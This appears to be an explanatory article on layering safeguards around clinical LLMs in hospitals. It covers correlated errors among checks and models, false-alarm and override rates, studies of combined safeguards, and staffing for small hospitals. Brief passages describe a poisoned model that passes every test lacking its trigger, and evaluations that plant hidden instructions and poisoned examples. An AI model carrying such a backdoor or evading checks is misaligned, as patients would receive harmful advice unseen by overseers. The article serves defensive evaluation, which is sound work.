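Testing each check separately would not show the hospital which of these cases it is in. The second check can miss 60% of the harmful examples the first one misses and still miss only 20% overall, if it catches about 97% of those the first one catches. In that case the other two checks add little protection, lowering the miss rate from 20% with the second check alone to 14.4% with all three. The hospital has to run all three on the same harmful examples and count how many get past every one.

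Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by different people can fail on the same ones.

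Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different information, as the dose formula and an LLM that reads the notes do. But even the formula and the pharmacist can miss the same error if both rely on the same wrong weight in the chart.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A hospital might choose a second LLM from another company, hoping it will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Two accurate models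 may therefore be worse at checking each other than their separate scores suggest.

Having several models vote doesn't eliminate the errors they share. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 LLMs on 200 radiology questions and combined some of them in four groups of three that decided by majority. The groups did better than the average model but, overall, slightly worse than their best member. On about 6% of questions, all three models chose the same wrong answer. If three models each erred independently on a fifth of the questions, all three would be wrong on less than 1% of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern outside medicine. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered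 correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

Better evidence helped far more than extra models in the radiology test. When the models also received a short explanation written by a clinician, the average rate of high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote these explanations, so this drop is an upper limit on how much good reference material could help. Ordinary retrieval from a radiology website reduced the rate only to 9.6%.

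LLMs can also fail to tell a correct note from a faulty one. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested models on pairs of texts, one correct and one containing an error. The models found the relevant passage but gave the same verdict on both versions. A checker that does this either misses the error or flags the correct version too, producing a false alarm for every error it finds.

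The errors of doctors and LLMs seem to differ more than those of two LLMs, based on a comparison on 2,133 written cases cited by Amoei and colleagues. This advantage is easy to lose once the doctor and the model interact. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. If the model was given the doctor's answer beforehand, its agreement is therefore weak confirmation.

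Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how much the clinician's and the model's errors overlap before adopting a tool. The clinician and the model answer the same cases separately, and reviewers count how often only one is wrong and how often both are. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the reviewers find both wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

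The audit needs a great many cases because the two are rarely wrong on the same case. Under the paper's suggested test, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review 20,000 cases for one tool. To the authors' knowledge, nobody has yet published a count of these shared errors from a hospital's own cases.

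### False alarms and overrides

Each check also flags some sound advice. Suppose 50 of 10,000 recommendations are harmful and each of the three checks wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950. If these false alarms are independent, 5.9% of the sound recommendations (1 − 0.98³), or about 585, will be flagged by at least one check.

| Out of 10,000 recommendations | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
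|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Harmful and missed | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Sound but flagged | 585 | 585 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 7% |

Even in the better case, about 12 of every 13 flags are wrong. The invented 2% may also be too low. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested commonly used filters on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. Three filters caught between 97.5% and 98.6% of the risky questions but blocked 3.8% to 7.4% of the harmless ones. A fourth blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions and caught just 46% of the risky ones. (These filters screen questions, not recommendations, so the rates are only a rough guide.)

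Hospitals already have experience with alerts that are mostly wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates for medication alerts can rise above 90%, and that overriding can become a habit. A high override rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if only 8% of flags are correct, a doctor who judges every one perfectly will override 92% of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) therefore reviewed both how often alerts were overridden and whether the overrides were appropriate.

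The danger is that doctors stop reading the flags. If they dismissed 90% of them without looking, they would act on only about 5 of the 49 correct ones, and 45 of the 50 harmful recommendations would go through. Even a smaller drop in attention can cancel the benefit of extra checks. The second check alone would flag 40 harmful recommendations and 199 sound ones. If doctors acted on 95% of its correct flags, they would stop 38 harmful recommendations. All three checks together would produce more than twice as many flags. Doctors might then act on only 75% of the correct ones and stop 37 harmful recommendations.

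The hospital could instead require two checks to agree before it interrupts anyone. If the checks' errors were independent, this rule would flag only 12 sound recommendations and 39 harmful ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 11 harmful recommendations instead of one. That tradeoff may be reasonable for recommendations about discharge paperwork, but hardly for those about anticoagulants.

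### Studies that tested safeguards together

The closest thing to a test on real patients used text messages rather than hospital orders. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 messages sent to a clinical network by patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. The researchers then tested fixed rules, simple statistical models and three recent LLMs, singly and in many combinations.

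They had set a target for working without a physician, which was to catch at least 80% of the hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of the harmless messages. No tool or combination met it. The best balanced combination caught 68.5% of hazards and passed 57.5% of harmless messages. Two arrangements caught enough hazards to be useful if a clinician reviewed every flagged message:

| Arrangement | Hazards caught | Hazards missed per 1,000 messages | Alerts per 1,000 messages |
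|---|---|---|---|
| A sensitive first screen | 85.5% | 12 | 729 |
| Review based on disagreement between tools | 93.9% | 5 | 878 |

These results are weaker than they look. The second arrangement flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages. A clinician who read that many at random would see about 88% of the hazards, only six percentage points fewer than the arrangement caught. At such a high alert rate, staff could read every message with little extra work. Short, informal messages may be harder to judge than a drug order accompanied by a full chart, so a hospital's own safeguards could do better.

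Rules around an LLM looked more successful in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026), a preprint from Duke University. Five automatic checks looked for problems in each answer, such as missing items, actions beyond the model's authority and incorrect use of other programs. The system tried to repair answers that failed, and withheld those it couldn't repair for a clinician to review. With this handoff, at most 6% of the answers that users saw broke a safety rule, whichever of five models wrote them. Without it, the rate ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the model. Adding a "critic" to pick out risky answers in advance gave no further benefit.

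Advice that followed the rules was sometimes still wrong. In the largest test, none of the answers that one model delivered broke a rule. An emergency physician then read 30 answers that had passed and rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. All five contained clinical reasoning errors, such as a misread laboratory result, which the checks weren't designed to find. With only one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share of potentially harmful answers could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

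Two smaller studies removed one safeguard at a time. *CareGuardAI* (2026) checks an LLM's answers to patients separately for clinical risk and for hallucinations. Without the hallucination check, 42% of answers exceeded the system's limit for hallucination risk, although clinical risk stayed low. Without the clinical check, 2% of answers exceeded the limit for clinical risk. The two checks therefore catch different problems, as layered safeguards should.

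*BreastXAgent* (2026), which classifies breast density on mammograms and writes a report, is a less reassuring case. All its reports passed a safety test with every component in place, and 87.5% passed without the final filter. Without the strict instructions in the prompt, none passed. The paper lists the instructions as the only part removed in that test, so the filter apparently failed to catch the unsafe reports that resulted. A filter that works only when the prompt has already done most of the work is not much of a second layer. (The study counts 160 reports, but every figure in this comparison is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so there may have been only 16 different cases.)

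No published study appears to have measured the combined effect of a full set of safeguards in a live hospital, or removed one to see what happened to patients. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an LLM that 1,028 people used across one hospital, with its own security framework, but the study measured adoption, not clinical outcomes. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers remove a safeguard, but a hospital adding a new one could introduce it ward by ward in random order and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting.

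### Opaque models with safeguards, or simpler models?

If the protection from combined safeguards is this uncertain, a hospital could choose a model that needs fewer of them. Abtahi questions whether black-box models, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, are appropriate for life-or-death decisions at all. Abtahi favours interpretable systems, which people can read and verify, and systems with built-in limits on their output.

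The best argument for this view is that tests only sample a model's behaviour. A poisoned LLM can pass every test that lacks the trigger, whereas a pharmacist who reads the apixaban rule can see what it will do for every patient. Limits on the output also make some corruption visible. Abtahi's example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements. If a corrupted model put a point in an anatomically impossible place, a simple program would detect the error. Abtahi also cites a diabetes model with built-in medical rules that was up to 80.5% accurate, comparable to black-box models.

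Limits of this kind catch impossible outputs but not plausible wrong ones, such as 5 mg of apixaban for the 82-year-old.

The case for capable but opaque models is that most questions doctors ask have no formula, and the answer is often in free text that a simple model can't use. Some checks, such as the dose formula, also work without any understanding of the model. When Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran fine-tuned one model in the Duke experiments, for example, its rate of rule violations without supervision rose by 13 to 38 percentage points, but the checks kept violations that reached users close to zero. They also found that the choice of model affected safety more than the checks did, so a hospital that gives up a capable model may lose more protection than it gains.

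In Basu and colleagues' study, a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted words, caught 97% of hazards but raised too many false alarms to meet the safety target for working alone. The LLMs, though more complex, also failed to meet it.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give both designs the same cases and the same amount of clinician time to review flags. They would plant wrong units, hidden instructions and poisoned examples, then count how often harmful advice ended up in an order and how often necessary advice never appeared. The result could be close. Suppose an opaque model gives harmful advice in 2% of cases and its safeguards stop 80% of it, leaving harmful advice in 0.4% of cases. A simpler model that gives harmful advice in 3% of cases would do better if its safeguards stopped 90% of it (leaving 0.3%) but worse if they stopped 85% (leaving 0.45%).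 Nobody has measured these rates for two real systems doing the same hospital task.

Whether to use an opaque model probably depends on the task. For a standard apixaban dose, the dosing formula is simpler and safer. But there may be no readable model that can answer a question about forty pages of notes, and the realistic alternative to an opaque one is a doctor with more time.

### What a small hospital can manage

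A small hospital has fewer patients and so fewer flags to review, but much of its other safety work is the same as a large hospital's. For example, both need about 300 error-free answers to conclude that the rate of dangerous errors is below about 1%. A hospital with 100 apixaban orders a week could collect these in three weeks, while one with five a week would need more than a year.

Reviewing each new tool also requires staff. Bryan Health System, an example in the white paper by Joyce and colleagues, has five groups that cover clinical, security, legal, quality and data questions. Each group has its own 12-question assessment, so a full review involves 60 questions. A central group first decides whether a tool needs a full review. In a hospital with one IT manager and a part-time compliance officer, those two people might have to answer most of the questions.

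The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide makes some allowance for this. A small hospital that uses an existing committee can also appoint a part-time liaison, such as the compliance officer, to coordinate the work. It may need a formal AI committee only above a threshold that it sets itself. But the guide's example threshold is five active AI systems or any single high-risk one, and the apixaban assistant alone would reach it.

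The guide also treats security as a responsibility hospitals share with vendors, and it supplies a questionnaire and contract language so that small hospitals don't have to write their own. Vendors' red-team reports can replace much of a hospital's own testing, but they can't cover the false-alarm rate among its patients or the workings of its laboratory feed, and the hospital still needs a pharmacist to read the flags.

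A cheap model may require a lot of staff time. In the Duke study's largest test, the automatic checks passed about 98% of answers from a model with 70 billion parameters, but only about 36% from one with 8 billion. At those rates, the checks would stop about 20 of every 1,000 answers from the larger model and 640 from the smaller. If a clinician spent five minutes on each stopped answer, the review would take less than two hours for the larger model and about 53 hours for the smaller.

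Hospitals can reduce these costs by pooling results. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations and reports back to each. Ten small hospitals with five apixaban orders each a week could collect 300 test answers in six weeks. The pooled result could still hide a fault at one site, such as a laboratory that reports in the wrong unit, so each hospital would have to keep checking its own inputs. Joyce and colleagues also suggest legal protection for hospitals that share safety data, and warn of an "AI divide" if poorer health systems get no technical support.

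According to EKFZ for Digital Health, the 2026 *Nature* review by Clusmann and colleagues recommends a local team in each institution to oversee AI, and central security operations centres to detect incidents across institutions and coordinate the response. These centres would do work for AI similar to that of ordinary security operations centres, which monitor networks for intrusions.

A central team could help most with faults that many hospitals share. Suppose a vendor's update introduces a dosing error, and each of 40 hospitals independently has a 10% chance of noticing it within a month. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.90⁴⁰, or about 99%, and the central team could then warn the rest. The warning is useful only if each hospital knows which model version it runs.

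The proposal leaves practical questions open, including who would pay and how quickly a centre would have to respond. Hospitals could send the centre model versions, error counts and fault descriptions without patient charts, which would avoid many of the privacy problems. The centre would also need strong security, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses at 40 hospitals would be valuable to an attacker.
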